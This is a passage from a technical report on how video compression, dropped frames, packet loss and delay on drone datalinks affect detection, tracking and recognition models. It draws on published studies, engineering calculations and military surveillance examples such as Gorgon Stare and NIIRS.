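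The contradiction comes largely from the scoring. Aqqa and colleagues had no human labels and treated each detector's own output on the uncompressed video as the truth, so any change counted as a loss. If a detector mistakes a shadow for a bag and compression removes the false box, this method lowers the score, whereas scoring against human labels would raise it. O'Byrne and colleagues started at CRF 22 with no uncompressed baseline, so their curve can't show any loss before that point.

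Together, the two tests suggest that a model's output changes well before its average accuracy falls. Some detections disappear, but at first corrected mistakes or new detections offset them. So even at bitrates where average accuracy has not yet fallen, the model may miss a particular target that it would have found in the original video.

Aqqa and colleagues also analyzed the types of errors made by YOLOv3, the most robust of their four detectors. At CRF 47, its mAP was 0.45, where 1 would mean full agreement with its output on the uncompressed video. Correcting every badly placed box, wrong label and false alarm would have raised this only to 0.51. Nearly all the rest of the gap came from objects that the detector missed or scored with too little confidence.

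### People and vehicles seen from drones

Drone video is harder to compress because the camera moves. Rudol, Doherty and colleagues (2024) tested this case for search and rescue in *UAV-Based Human Body Detector Selection and Fusion for Geolocated Saliency Map Generation*. They filmed people from drones at four locations and selected 69 minutes of video. They encoded it at 1024 by 576 pixels and 30 frames per second with H.264, H.265 and VP9, an open codec of about the same generation as H.265. The bitrates ranged from 20 Mbit/s down to 50 kbit/s.

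The detectors generally lost no accuracy down to 2.5 Mbit/s, or even 1 Mbit/s, with any of the codecs. Below that, accuracy fell quickly with H.264 and more slowly with VP9. H.265 preserved accuracy best, and still did so fairly well at 500 kbit/s. At this picture size and frame rate, 2.5 and 1 Mbit/s correspond to 0.14 and 0.057 bits per pixel. The example stream, at 0.058 bits per pixel, would be at the very bottom of the range where accuracy is unaffected, with no margin for a weaker signal.

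That estimate is pessimistic in one respect, because Rudol and colleagues chose the fastest encoder settings to keep delays short, which made compression less efficient. Slower settings would move the knee to a lower bitrate. But the example stream has half their frame rate, so more changes from one frame to the next, and the encoder needs more bits per frame for the same quality.

Two of the detectors had almost flat curves because they shrink each frame to 300 by 300 pixels before detecting people, which removes much of the fine detail whether or not compression has already removed it. Their accuracy was low at every bitrate, so the flatness of their curves was not an advantage.

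The people in this test were fairly large. About 79% of them covered between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels, and only 16% were smaller. VisDrone, a large public collection of drone pictures, is much harder. Its test pictures contain 47 labelled objects on average. Of these objects, 68% cover less than 32 × 32 pixels and 36% cover less than 16 × 16, a size Qi and colleagues call tiny.

In November 2026, Qi and colleagues compressed all 1,610 of these test pictures as whole frames with AVIF, a still-picture format based on the AV1 video codec. They then ran YOLOv8m, a 2023 detector trained on VisDrone. The AP figures below use a scale of 0 to 100 and are averaged over several overlap thresholds.

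| Bits per pixel | AP, tiny objects | Change | AP, all objects | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 8.72 | – | 22.92 | – |
| 0.25 | 5.25 | −40% | 19.61 | −14% |
| 0.20 | 4.58 | −47% | 18.34 | −20% |
| 0.10 | 2.18 | −75% | 13.62 | −41% |

Accuracy falls with bitrate at all of these rates, even when objects of all sizes are counted. At 0.20 bits per pixel, the detector lost almost half its average precision for tiny objects, more than twice the proportional loss for all objects. In one crowded picture, it found 43 of 79 tiny objects before compression and 10 after compression to 0.19 bits per pixel.

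These figures don't directly predict results for video, because Qi and colleagues coded every frame as a still, so the codec couldn't copy anything from earlier frames. A video encoder would need fewer bits for the same quality. The savings would be large with a fixed camera and smaller with a circling one, but the test didn't measure how much. The baseline AP of 8.72 also means that the detector handled tiny objects badly even in perfect pictures. Part of the drop in AP may come from boxes that compression shifted slightly, rather than from objects the detector missed.

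### Do newer models cope better?

Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 and the networks in the search-and-rescue test are old. With a better model, accuracy might not start to fall sharply until a lower bitrate, but the few recent tests give little support for this.

Masykuroh compared five detectors at three quality levels and again found that accuracy levels off as the bitrate rises. YOLOv5 was the most robust to compression, while the newer YOLOv8 was among the more sensitive. In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025), which used video from a vehicle on the road, YOLOv8 detected fewer objects under H.264 and H.265 than under MJPEG, a codec that compresses each frame separately. Bicycles became nearly undetectable at low H.265 quality.

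That second test found H.265 more harmful than H.264, the reverse of the drone result. The results probably differ because Rudol and colleagues compared the codecs at equal bitrates, whereas the road test compared them by quality setting. At a low setting, H.265 video can look worse than H.264 video just because it uses fewer bits. The comparison at equal bitrates is more relevant to a link with a fixed capacity.

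*A PPO-Based Bitrate Allocation Conditional Diffusion Model for Remote Sensing Image Compression* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It tested YOLO11 and YOLO12 on drone images before and after compression with a learned codec, in which a neural network rebuilds the image. The scores for vehicles and buildings changed by about 0.02 or less. However, the test used still images, and a neural codec of this kind needs far more computing power than the encoders that drones carry today. The result shows that modern detectors can work on reconstructed images, but it doesn't show how well they work on H.264 video sent over a weak link.

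Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words, could in principle use more context than a detector. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, tested such models on more than a million compressed images. They attribute the loss in accuracy partly to information that compression has destroyed and partly to the model's failure to cope with unfamiliar artifacts in a picture that still holds the answer. They conclude that only the second part can be reduced. A stronger model may therefore improve accuracy where enough detail survives, but it can't recover a target of 4 by 2 pixels from a block that the codec has made flat, and can only guess from the surroundings.

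A radar study allows a cleaner comparison between a weaker and a stronger model. *Task-Based Evaluation of Raw Radar Data Compression* (Chrabot, 2026, later corrected) used synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path. In one test, Chrabot trained a small neural network to tell apart three Soviet-designed armoured vehicles, the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72. The training pictures were all uncompressed, and the test used 300 other pictures at many compression levels.

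A second version of the network trained with a different schedule and with shifted copies of the pictures. Its accuracy on uncompressed pictures rose from 86.0% to 89.3%. Under strong compression, most of that advantage disappeared:

| Compression (bits per radar sample) | Original classifier | Stronger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 89.3% |
| H.265, 1.38 | 47.7% | 48.0% |
| JPEG2000, 0.98 | 55.3% | 57.7% |

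The accuracy curve kept the same shape with the stronger classifier, which stayed close to its full accuracy at 3.5 bits per sample and above with both codecs, then fell sharply below about 2 bits. An accuracy of 48% is poor, since guessing among three classes would give about 33%.

This evidence is useful because the targets are military and only the training changed between the two versions. It is also modest, because 300 pictures give a sampling error of about 2 percentage points and both versions were small networks of the same design. Chrabot fixed the study's main detection criterion before reading the results, but presents the stronger classifier as a robustness check. Each radar sample consists of two numbers, so the bit counts don't convert into bits per pixel of ordinary video. In ordinary video too, higher accuracy on clean pictures probably doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on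 compressed ones.

The same study shows why the choice of accuracy measure matters. Chrabot ran a simple detector, which marks any point much brighter than its surroundings, on a radar picture of the port of Vancouver. After JPEG2000 compression to 2 bits per sample, the detector still produced 91% of its original 22,860 detections, but it also produced 34,916 new ones. A plot of recall would look almost flat, even though an operator would see a picture full of false alarms. YOLOv3 mostly missed objects instead, so the main type of error depends on the kind of detector. For simple bright-spot detectors, such as some used on infrared video, false alarms deserve at least as much attention as missed targets.

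### The case for robustness

O'Byrne and colleagues conclude that detection is generally robust to moderate compression, and the curves from Rudol and colleagues point the same way. Applied to a military drone, the argument has these premises:

- Rate–accuracy curves have a flat part.
- Military targets resemble the targets in the tests.
- Real links carry enough data to stay on the flat part.

If all of them hold, compression costs a model on the ground very little.

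#### A flat part exists, but not at one bitrate

The evidence for a flat part of the curve is good when people have labelled the test data and the objects are reasonably large. The flat part appears with different codecs, detectors and cameras, and a plausible explanation is that mild compression removes noise along with detail. O'Byrne and colleagues also cite an earlier test by Poyser and colleagues in which recognition of human actions dropped significantly only above CRF 40. The results of Aqqa and colleagues are more a reason for caution about individual detections than evidence against the flat part.

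The location of the flat part is much less certain. This table lists the lowest rate at which each test showed no clear loss.

| Test | Targets | Lowest rate without clear loss (bits per pixel) |
|---|---|---|
| Kerekes and colleagues | Infrared vehicles, 3–40 pixels across | About 1.4 |
| Rudol and colleagues | People, mostly 32 × 32 to 96 × 96 pixels | 0.057–0.14 |
| Qi and colleagues, stills | Drone pictures, 68% of objects under 32 × 32 pixels | Above 0.25 |

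The surveillance test is missing because its videos had several resolutions, so a single figure in bits per pixel would mean little. The other figures differ by a factor of more than 20, partly because the tests differ in target size, picture size and whether they used stills or video. "Moderate compression" therefore has no fixed meaning, since a rate that is moderate for a person filmed from a low-flying drone is severe for a distant car.

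#### Military targets are often smaller and fainter

In the example video, a car 5 metres long and 2 metres wide covers 40 by 16 pixels, or 640 in all. Four fifths of the people in the search-and-rescue test appear larger than that. A person half a metre across, seen from directly above, covers about 4 by 4 pixels. At twice the distance, the car covers only 20 by 8 pixels, or 160 in all, which Qi and colleagues class as tiny. VisDrone is therefore a better guide to surveillance from a distance than the surveillance-camera or rescue footage, although its objects are civilian.

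Contrast may also differ. Crews camouflage military vehicles and park them under trees or nets to reduce their contrast, and targets with less contrast are less likely to survive compression. None of these test sets was built around such targets. In one airborne scene from Chrabot's radar data, a parked car that stood out strongly remained detectable at 19 of 20 compression settings, while many weaker detections disappeared much earlier. This suggests that camouflaged vehicles may also be lost earlier, which an average over conspicuous targets would not show.

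*Lost in Compression* (2022), which examines how compression affects infrared detection of objects of different sizes, notes that relatively few studies have tested neural networks on compressed thermal images. The seeker footage only partly addresses this shortage, because its images are tiny and the recognizers tested on it were not neural networks.

The premise holds for a large, well-lit vehicle filmed from nearby. For small or hidden targets, the civilian results are probably too optimistic, though it is less clear by how much.

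#### Many links fall near or below the knee

A large aircraft such as the Global Hawk faces little risk of losing recognition accuracy to compression when it has a direct link to its ground station. The American convention of 0.16 bits per pixel for high-definition video is just above the range where the rescue detectors began to fail, but well below the 0.25 at which Qi and colleagues already found losses.

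Small drones have less bitrate to spare. In Shirey and colleagues' flights with simple antennas, the link could carry 0.36 bits per pixel at 1 mile, which is comfortably enough for targets the size of the people in the rescue test. At 3 miles it could carry only 0.07, which is within the range where recognition accuracy began to fall. The stream would need about 3.5 Mbit/s to reach even 0.25 bits per pixel.

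Sending a smaller picture leaves more bits for each pixel, but it also shrinks the targets. At half the width and height, the example stream has 0.23 bits per pixel, which looks safe on the curve for rescue footage. The car is then a tiny object, however, and the curve for tiny objects has a higher safe rate.

Average link rates overstate accuracy even more, because extra data above the knee brings no gain to offset the losses below it. A link that spends half its time at 2.32 Mbit/s and half at 0.12 Mbit/s averages 1.22 Mbit/s. At a steady 1.22 Mbit/s, the surveillance detector would score an F1 of about 0.9. On the varying link, it would score 0.89 half the time and 0.76 the other half, or roughly 0.83 overall.

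This is therefore the argument's weakest premise when a small drone is more than a few miles out or when any drone is being jammed. A good average score on a civilian test is no reason to trust a model in those conditions. It is safer to assume that the model still finds large vehicles but misses a substantial share of the people and distant cars it would have found in the original picture.

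## Dropped frames, lost packets and damaged video

Most accuracy figures for compressed video apply to video that reaches the model complete, undamaged and on time. On a real datalink, the encoder may drop frames to save bits, the radio may lose packets, and the video arrives late. Finer quantization fixes none of these problems, although people often group them with compression.

The effect of dropped frames, lost packets and damaged video depends on how a model uses the video. A single-frame detector processes each picture separately. A tracker links detections from successive frames into the path of one vehicle. Some models rely on motion, for example by marking whatever changes against a still background.

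| | Single-frame detection | Tracking | Models that use motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames left out on purpose | Intact pictures, but fewer of them | Longer jumps between positions | Movement too coarse to follow |
| Packets lost on the link | Targets missing, smeared or out of date | Broken or misdirected tracks | False movement or a frozen scene |
| Delay | Correct detection, old position | Little harm if steady, but old positions | Little harm if steady, but late alerts |

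### Fewer frames per second

A 5-metre car driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) below a camera with a resolution of 0.1 metres per pixel is 50 pixels long in the image. Many trackers match a box in one frame to the box in the next frame that overlaps it most, using the same overlap measure used to score detections.

| Frames per second | Movement between frames (pixels) | Overlap of the car's old and new boxes |
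|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 0.82 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 75 | 0 |

A tracker that requires an overlap of 0.3, a common setting, would lose the car at 5 frames per second. At 2 frames per second, the boxes don't touch. A person half a metre across who walks at 1.5 m/s produces the same overlaps, because the person is a tenth of the car's size and moves at a tenth of its speed. The table also assumes that software has aligned the frames to the ground. Without this alignment, the aircraft's movement adds to the jump between frames.

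A tracker can instead predict where the car will be. Once it has estimated the car's speed, even 2 frames per second may be enough, because if the car starts braking at 4 m/s², the prediction is only half a metre off by the next frame. The first match is harder because the speed is still unknown. If the tracker picks the nearest box, it will select the car behind whenever that car follows at less than 15 metres, measured from centre to centre.

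Xu (2026), in *Semantics First, Pixels Later*, measured the effect of a lower frame rate on drone video. Xu used a detector and a tracker to find convergences, events in which at least three people or vehicles move towards each other. The system found 69% of them at 30 frames per second and 28% at 4.3. Xu reused the detections from the full-rate video, so picture quality did not cause the drop. Some of the drop may come from settings chosen for 30 frames per second, and most of the footage shows people on a single sports ground.

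Dropping frames frees bits for the remaining ones. Xu also compared two ways of fitting video into about 32 kbit/s, a half-scale picture at 5 frames per second and a quarter-scale picture at 30. With either one, the tracker found no more than 26% of the events, compared with 68% at 1 Mbit/s, so the choice between sharpness and smoothness hardly mattered at the lower bitrate.

### What operators needed

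Studies of human operators are relevant here because they used military targets, although people and models fail differently. *Application of Operator Video Bandwidth Compression/Reduction Research to RPV System Design* (Hershberger and Farnochi, 1981) reviewed such studies for a US Army drone. In three of them, operators detected or recognized targets about as well at 1 frame per second as at higher rates. One study tested rates as low as 0.23 frames per second and found no loss beyond the wait for the first picture.

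Tracking needed a higher frame rate. In a simulation, operators tried to keep a camera pointed at a tank that was initially 3 kilometres away. Their error was 0.70 milliradians (about 2 metres at that distance) at 30 frames per second and 1.5 milliradians (about 4.5 metres) at 3.75 frames per second. The error rose steeply below 3.75 frames per second.

Better controls could make up for missing frames. In *Video Bandwidth Reduction/Compression Research for the Army Remotely Piloted Vehicle System* (Agin, Hershberger and Lukosevicius, 1980), operators searched for a target and then centred the camera on it. Searching required about 2 frames per second. Centring required a higher rate with ordinary controls, but it worked even at 0.12 frames per second when the system held the picture steady relative to the ground and showed where the camera would point next. A tracker that aligns frames and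 predicts movement has a similar advantage.

Swartz and colleagues later used imagery from real missions and found that lower frame rates and lower resolution each worsened operators' performance. Which had more influence depended on the measure. This fits the older results, although the study's summary gives no figures.

A very low frame rate can also cause video to miss a target entirely. Hershberger and Farnochi calculated that at 0.12 frames per second, a drone flying at 130 km/h and 1,000 metres would cross the ground covered by a narrow camera view in 7.8 seconds. The next picture would come after 8.5 seconds, so the video would never show a strip of ground between consecutive pictures. Even without such gaps, a low frame rate gives a detector fewer chances to find a target that is visible only briefly.

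### Gorgon Stare

The US Air Force's Gorgon Stare is an example of a military system with a low frame rate, though it doesn't isolate the effect of frame rate. It is a pod for the Reaper drone with up to 12 cameras, according to FlightGlobal, and it films a wide area at once. Popular Science's *The Air Force's Unblinking 'Gorgon Stare' System Appears Half-Blind in Early Tests* reports that the cameras sent 2 frames per second to reduce the amount of data, at half the resolution of a normal drone camera.

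The Air Force's 53rd Wing tested Gorgon Stare in late 2010 and judged it "not operationally effective" in a draft memo. Defense One's *Gorgon Stare test uncovers major glitches* (2011) lists marginal to poor imagery, gaps where the pictures from different cameras met, and difficulty finding and identifying targets, particularly people. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *All Eyes on Gorgon Stare*, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that the cameras had trouble tracking people by day and vehicles at night.

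The Air Force disputed the memo's importance. In a statement published by Air & Space Forces Magazine (2011), it said that a revised version in January listed three issues, all with fixes in place. One concerned the image and map coordinates at the ground station. David Deptula, a retired general who had headed Air Force intelligence and surveillance, blamed the testing process and human error. The service's vice chief of staff later testified that the faults were fixed or nearly fixed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Breedlove Sheds Light on Gorgon Stare*.

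At 2 frames per second, a car travelling at 15 m/s moves one and a half times its own length between frames, so trouble with tracking is unsurprising. But resolution, poor infrared imagery and badly stitched images could each have caused some of the trouble. The published accounts don't separate these causes, and they describe people watching the video rather than a recognition model.

### How one lost packet damages many frames

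Suppose a link loses 1% of packets, independently of each other, and each frame takes 10 packets. The chance that a frame arrives whole is

0.99^10 = 0.90

A group of pictures with 30 frames takes 300 packets, and the chance that all of them arrive is

0.99^300 = 0.05

The second figure matters because most frames in a group build on earlier ones. If a packet is missing from the third frame, the decoder cannot correctly reconstruct part of the picture. It then builds the fourth frame by copying that part from the third and adding new changes, so the error passes to the fourth frame and on to later ones. Motion vectors can also spread the damage to other parts of the picture. The damage normally lasts until the next independently coded frame. If one damaged packet spoils every later frame in its group, only about 30% of all frames are free of damage, even though 90% arrived whole.

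The part of the picture showing a particular target is clean more often than that. If each packet carries a tenth of the picture and the damage stays in place, that part is clean in about 86% of frames. The true figure lies between the two, depending on how far motion spreads the damage.

When part of a frame is lost, decoders try to conceal the gap. The simplest method copies the same area from the previous frame. With a still camera, this restores a parked truck almost perfectly, but a moving truck appears in its old position, and a truck that has just come into view may be missing. Better methods shift the copy to match the motion of neighbouring blocks or fill in from the surrounding pixels. Some decoders instead discard damaged frames and freeze the picture. A detector can still assign full confidence to what it finds in an old or patched picture, because the pixels may contain no sign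 that they are out of date.

Drone video can be more vulnerable to bit errors than older research suggests. Hershberger and Farnochi describe a test in which jamming corrupted one bit in 100 without hurting operators' recognition of vehicles, but that system coded each picture separately. Modern codecs pack their data so tightly that one wrong bit can make the rest of a packet unreadable. At an error rate of one bit in 100, practically no 12,000-bit packet would be intact unless the radio corrected the errors first.

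### What protection costs

Shorter groups end the damage sooner but need more independently coded frames, which are large. The table assumes that an independently coded frame takes five times as much data as a predicted one. For simplicity, the loss calculation uses 10 packets for every frame, regardless of type.

| Frames per group | Groups that arrive whole | Frames free of damage | Data needed, compared with 30-frame groups |
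|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5% | 30% | 1 |
| 10 | 37% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 4.4 |

On a link with fixed capacity, coding frames independently more often leaves fewer bits for the rest of the video. Shortening each group from 30 frames to 10 would make quantization coarser by about two steps of the quantization parameter, which may be worthwhile. Coding every frame independently would use far too many bits for a stream that is already short of them.

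With intra refresh, the encoder codes a strip of each frame independently and moves the strip along until it has renewed the whole picture, instead of sending one large frame. Damage then disappears gradually, and no frame is much larger than the others.

Error correction adds repair packets that let the receiver rebuild missing ones. If a frame's ten packets are sent with two repair packets, the receiver can rebuild the frame after losing up to two of the twelve. At 1% independent loss, 99.4% of 30-frame groups would then be recoverable instead of 5%, but the sender would have to transmit 20% more data. Resending only the lost packets takes less capacity, but the receiver has to wait for them.

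### Why losses come in bursts

The calculation for repair packets depends on losses being independent, which they rarely are on an aircraft's link. Tian, Chen and Kam (2026), in *Robust Semantic Transmission for Low-Altitude UAVs*, describe how buildings and terrain block the path between a low-flying drone and its receiver. The blockage lasts as long as the drone is behind the obstacle. Even without a complete blockage, the signal changes gradually along the flight path. Their model gives the correlation between the signal's shadowing at one moment and the next as

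ρ = exp(−vT / d)

where v is the drone's speed, T the time between the two moments and d the distance over which the surroundings change. For a drone at 20 m/s and a distance of 50 metres, the correlation is 0.96 after a tenth of a second and 0.14 after five seconds. If a packet fails because the signal is weak, the next one will probably fail too.

This is a model rather than a measurement, but it fits the repeated outages on the long-range flights by Shirey and colleagues.

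Losing packets in bursts damages fewer groups of frames than losing the same number independently. Suppose a link still loses 1% of its packets, but all in a one-second outage every 100 seconds. At 30 frames per second, each outage affects at most two 30-frame groups, so at least 98% of groups arrive whole, compared with 5% under independent loss. The average detection score would barely fall, but the car at 15 m/s would travel 15 metres unseen during each outage, and any repair packets sent in that time would also be lost. Spreading repair data over a longer period would help but would add delay.

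In Tian and colleagues' method, the receiver also generates plausible texture for parts of a picture that never arrived. That texture may look convincing without being evidence of what was there.

### Tests on lossy video

Few published experiments run recognition models on video from lossy links. Chang and Fu (2022), in *Lost in Transmission*, call the subject relatively understudied. They streamed civilian video in H.264 over an emulated UDP link and ran several kinds of model on the received video. The scores below are for PrDIMP, which tracks one object. They range from 0 to 100 and measure how well its boxes overlap the true ones.

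| Packets lost | Tracking score |
|---|---|
| None | 61.6 |
| 0.1% | 61.0 |
| 1% | 51.8 |
| 10% | 25.6 |
| 20% | 16.4 |

The tracker's performance starts to fall at a packet loss rate between 0.1% and 1%, roughly as expected from the group-of-pictures calculation. Shirey and colleagues lost more than 5% of their test signals even at 1 mile. If a link lost video packets at a similar rate, this tracker would perform much worse, although the result would be different if the losses came in bursts.

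On an emulated mobile link with a capacity of 2.64 Mbit/s and no random packet loss, four trackers still scored between 40 and 42, compared with 58 to 62 on a clean link. The stream probably exceeded the link's capacity and overflowed the queue, which an adaptive encoder would try to prevent.

Chang and Fu's scoring was lenient by the standards of live surveillance. They matched each received frame to the original frame it most resembled, so a frozen or late picture could still score well. They also scored only the video that arrived, although in a live system the missing part would count as a failure. PrDIMP scored higher on a 0.12 Mbit/s link (69.1) than on a 100 Mbit/s link (60.9) because the slow link cut the videos short and left less to track.

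They also tested models that outline objects in each frame. On the worst link, with 4.8% loss and 0.57 Mbit/s, one model's score fell from 96 to 14. Only one clip remained readable on every link, so this result doesn't establish how large the drop usually is. Action recognition also got worse, and training on damaged clips recovered little of the lost performance.

*SkyHaul* (2020) reports a rare test of object detection on video from a drone. For two networks of relay drones, it measured how closely detections on the received video matched those on the lossless recording. Agreement was 97% on the better network and as low as 10% on the weaker one, which lost frame data. The 10% figure came from a 440 Mbit/s stream, hundreds of times more than a small drone's link carries, so it shows the effect of an overloaded network and is weak evidence about typical drone video.

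Xu emulated links as slow as 0.3 kbit/s but tested packet loss only on short event records, not on video. None of these experiments used military footage or a jammed radio. The direction of the effect is clear, but these results are not enough to estimate its size for a particular military drone.

### False movement without any loss

Compression can also create changes between frames even when every packet arrives. In *Video Coding Layer Optimization For Target Detection*, Pearlstein, Patel and Aved, of the College of New Jersey and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, show how this affects moving-object detection. They moved a synthetic car of 19 by 15 pixels across three still backgrounds: flat grey, a fixed noisy pattern and an aerial picture of the college. They added either barely visible or strong random noise and compressed the video with H.264 and H.265. To keep delay low, they used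 intra refresh, with a full cycle every 15 frames.

The detector learns the usual range of each pixel and marks those that fall outside it. It groups marked pixels into regions, and a large region suggests a moving object. With both codecs, the detector perfectly distinguished frames with the car from frames without it up to a quantization parameter of 32. On the noisy pattern with H.265, detecting every car at 34 meant false alarms in about 10% of frames, or three per second. At 38 and above, the detector could not find the car.

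Large false regions appeared even on flat grey with barely visible noise. The compressed background hardly changed most of the time, so the detector adapted to almost no variation. When intra refresh recoded a strip, the detector classified the small change in pixel values as movement. Intra refresh can therefore cause false alarms, although it is used to repair picture damage from lost packets.

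H.265 did much worse than H.264 at the same bitrate on the grey background with strong noise. Pearlstein and colleagues suggest that H.265 used bits to signal prediction options that were useless for random noise. Coding blocks independently also produced false lines from the noise, which the detector took for objects. Rudol and colleagues found that H.265 did better than H.264 in real drone footage. The two results don't conflict, because Rudol and colleagues tested detectors that process single pictures of textured scenes, while Pearlstein and colleagues tested a motion detector on a nearly empty, noisy scene.

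The warning applies most directly to a noisy infrared camera watching a fixed area. A circling drone would first have to align its frames, which adds errors of its own, and a neural detector may ignore such patches. Pearlstein and colleagues recommend removing noise before encoding. They also propose widening the detector's tolerance as quantization gets coarser, but give no results for that change.

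*Evaluating the Effect of Compression on Video Temporal Consistency* (Zsoldos, 2026) measured how steady video remains from frame to frame after compression, using 44 high-definition sequences, four codecs and bitrates from 1 to 8 Mbit/s. At 50 frames per second, these bitrates equal 0.01 to 0.08 bits per pixel, a range that includes the example drone stream. Irregular movement, such as water or crowds, caused more instability than stronger but regular movement, such as a camera pan. With H.264, raising the bitrate from 2 to 8 Mbit/s reduced temporal distortion by over 30% in sequences with regular movement, but by less than 10% in those with irregular movement.

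This suggests that in drone video, waves and moving crowds may flicker more than ground that moves steadily through the picture. Zsoldos ran no recognition model, so the effect on recognising boats or people in such scenes is a guess. Zsoldos argues that irregular motion makes encoders restart with independently coded frames more often, but this explanation is weaker than the measurement, because the group labelled as predictable had slightly more of these restarts.

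### Delay

The encoder, the radio queue, the link and the decoder each delay the video, and the model adds its own processing time. Large frames lengthen the queue. In the example stream of 0.8 Mbit/s, with 30-frame groups and the same five-to-one ratio of frame sizes, an independently coded frame would take 0.29 seconds to send, more than four times the interval between frames. This is one reason low-delay systems prefer intra refresh. They also avoid frames that depend on later ones, because the decoder would have to wait for the later frames.

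Xu measured the age of the newest complete frame on emulated links, using H.265 set for low delay. At 10 kbit/s, that frame was under a second old 98% of the time. At 1 kbit/s, its median age was 5.9 seconds. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 7.5 metres in half a second and 88 metres in 5.9 seconds. These ages exclude propagation delay and the time taken to resend packets, so they would be higher on a satellite link.

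A steady delay doesn't make a target harder to detect, and a tracker can still match boxes because the intervals between frames stay the same. Varying delay causes errors if the tracker calculates speed from when a frame arrives instead of when the camera recorded it. Mismatched times can also cause errors in map positions. If software combines a frame with aircraft position data from half a second later, and the aircraft flies at 40 m/s, even a parked vehicle's position is off by 20 metres.

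## Picture quality for viewers and usefulness to a model

Engineers often judge a datalink by a quality score or by whether a person can work with the video, because labelling footage and running a recognition model on it takes time. For example, *AQUILA* (2025), a design for a long-range drone link, measures picture quality mainly with VMAF, a score built to match viewers' opinions, and does not measure recognition accuracy. Video that is good enough for a viewer may or may not let a model find the target.

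### Quality scores

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the average error per pixel, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the highest possible pixel value, 255 for 8-bit video. MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the original and compressed pixels. An MSE of 1, roughly an error of one grey level per pixel, gives 48.1 dB. At 38 dB, which the Range Commanders Council considers a reasonable benchmark for live streaming at test ranges, the typical error is about 3 grey levels.

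A small target hardly affects PSNR, which would stay high even if an encoder erased the 4 by 2 target from the earlier example, 12 grey levels brighter than the ground, and reproduced everything else perfectly.

| Area measured | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Whole frame, 1280 by 720 pixels | 0.00125 | 77 dB |
| The 16 by 16 macroblock around the target | 4.5 | 42 dB |
| The target's own eight pixels | 144 | 27 dB |

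A frame can get a nearly perfect PSNR score over the whole picture even though its only target is gone. *Video compression quality metrics correlation with aided target recognition (ATR) applications* (Grim and Szu, 1998) used a localized PSNR on tactical infrared video, which reduces this problem but requires knowing which part of the picture matters.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) is meant to come closer to human vision. It compares small windows of the two pictures by brightness, contrast and structure:

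SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance of the two windows. The constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit video, keep the result stable in flat areas. Identical windows score 1. An 8 by 8 window that contained the erased target scores about 0.79, but only 99 of the frame's roughly 900,000 windows overlap the target, so the frame's average stays above 0.9999.

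Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion (VMAF), which Netflix developed with academic partners, predicts how viewers would rate a video's quality. According to *High-Quality, ROS Compatible Video Encoding and Decoding for High-Definition Datasets* (2024), VMAF measures how much visual information and detail survive compression, and how much the picture changes over time. A model trained on people's ratings combines these measurements into a score from 0 to 100 for each frame, and the video's score is the average. A VMAF of 70 corresponds to a rating between "good" and "fair".

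Researchers mostly validate picture quality measures by how well they agree with human ratings, according to *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (2025). PSNR, SSIM and VMAF need the original picture for comparison. The encoder on the aircraft has it, but a ground station doesn't and so can't calculate these scores for live video.

### Interpretability scales

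Military analysts rate pictures by what they can do with them. The National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS) runs from 0, for a picture that nobody can interpret, to 9. At level 1, an analyst can tell runways from taxiways at a large airfield, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide*. SpaceNews traces the scale to a team of American photo interpreters and satellite builders in 1972. *National imagery interpretability rating scales (NIIRS)* (1997) explains that they needed it because resolution and other simple physical measures did not adequately predict what an analyst could learn from a picture.

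Each level still corresponds roughly to a ground resolved distance, the smallest detail on the ground that a viewer can separate. IEEE's *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* (2022) gives 0.40 to 0.75 metres for level 6 and 0.20 to 0.40 metres for level 7. In the example drone stream, a 5-metre car is 40 pixels long, so each pixel covers 0.125 metres. Separating two details takes at least two pixels, or 0.25 metres, which puts the stream at level 7 at best. Halving the picture's width and height in pixels lowers the limit to level 6. Blurring from the codec can lower the rating further.

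Engineers can use the General Image Quality Equation to estimate a rating without an analyst. Its three inputs are the width of ground each pixel covers, the sharpness of edges and the signal-to-noise ratio (Jaffe, Zelinski and Sakla, 2019, *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*). None of them measures compression directly, so the estimate could remain high even if a codec keeps the sharp edge of a roof but flattens a faint truck beside it.

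NIIRS was made for still pictures. Irvine, Aviles and colleagues noted in *Developing an Interpretability Scale for Motion Imagery* that video had no comparable scale. The Motion Imagery Standards Board has since standardized Video NIIRS, which rates video by the tasks an analyst can perform with it.

Both scales are about human analysts. Jaffe and colleagues tested whether neural networks need the same image qualities. They simulated satellite cameras with different lenses, trained networks on the resulting pictures and compared the networks' accuracy with the estimated NIIRS ratings. They concluded that human and machine interpretability differ significantly. They did not test a codec, and part of the difference could be because most of the simulated cameras fell outside the range that the equation assumes.

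### Operators and compressed drone video

The US Army studied compression for its planned Mini-RPV, a small reconnaissance drone, because a narrower video signal is harder to jam. In the same 1980 project that tested frame rates, Agin and colleagues measured how well people found and named vehicles in compressed pictures.

Researchers inserted pictures of model vehicles into aerial photographs and showed them to twelve observers. Each target grew in 15 steps from 3 display lines high to about 47. At every step, the observers reported anything that looked like a target, and once they had found the target, they tried to identify it as an armoured personnel carrier, tank, self-propelled gun, truck or jeep. They succeeded at smaller target sizes when the picture quality was better.

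| Bits per pixel | Compression ratio | Lines needed for detection | Lines needed for recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 to 6.0 | Up to 3.75:1 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
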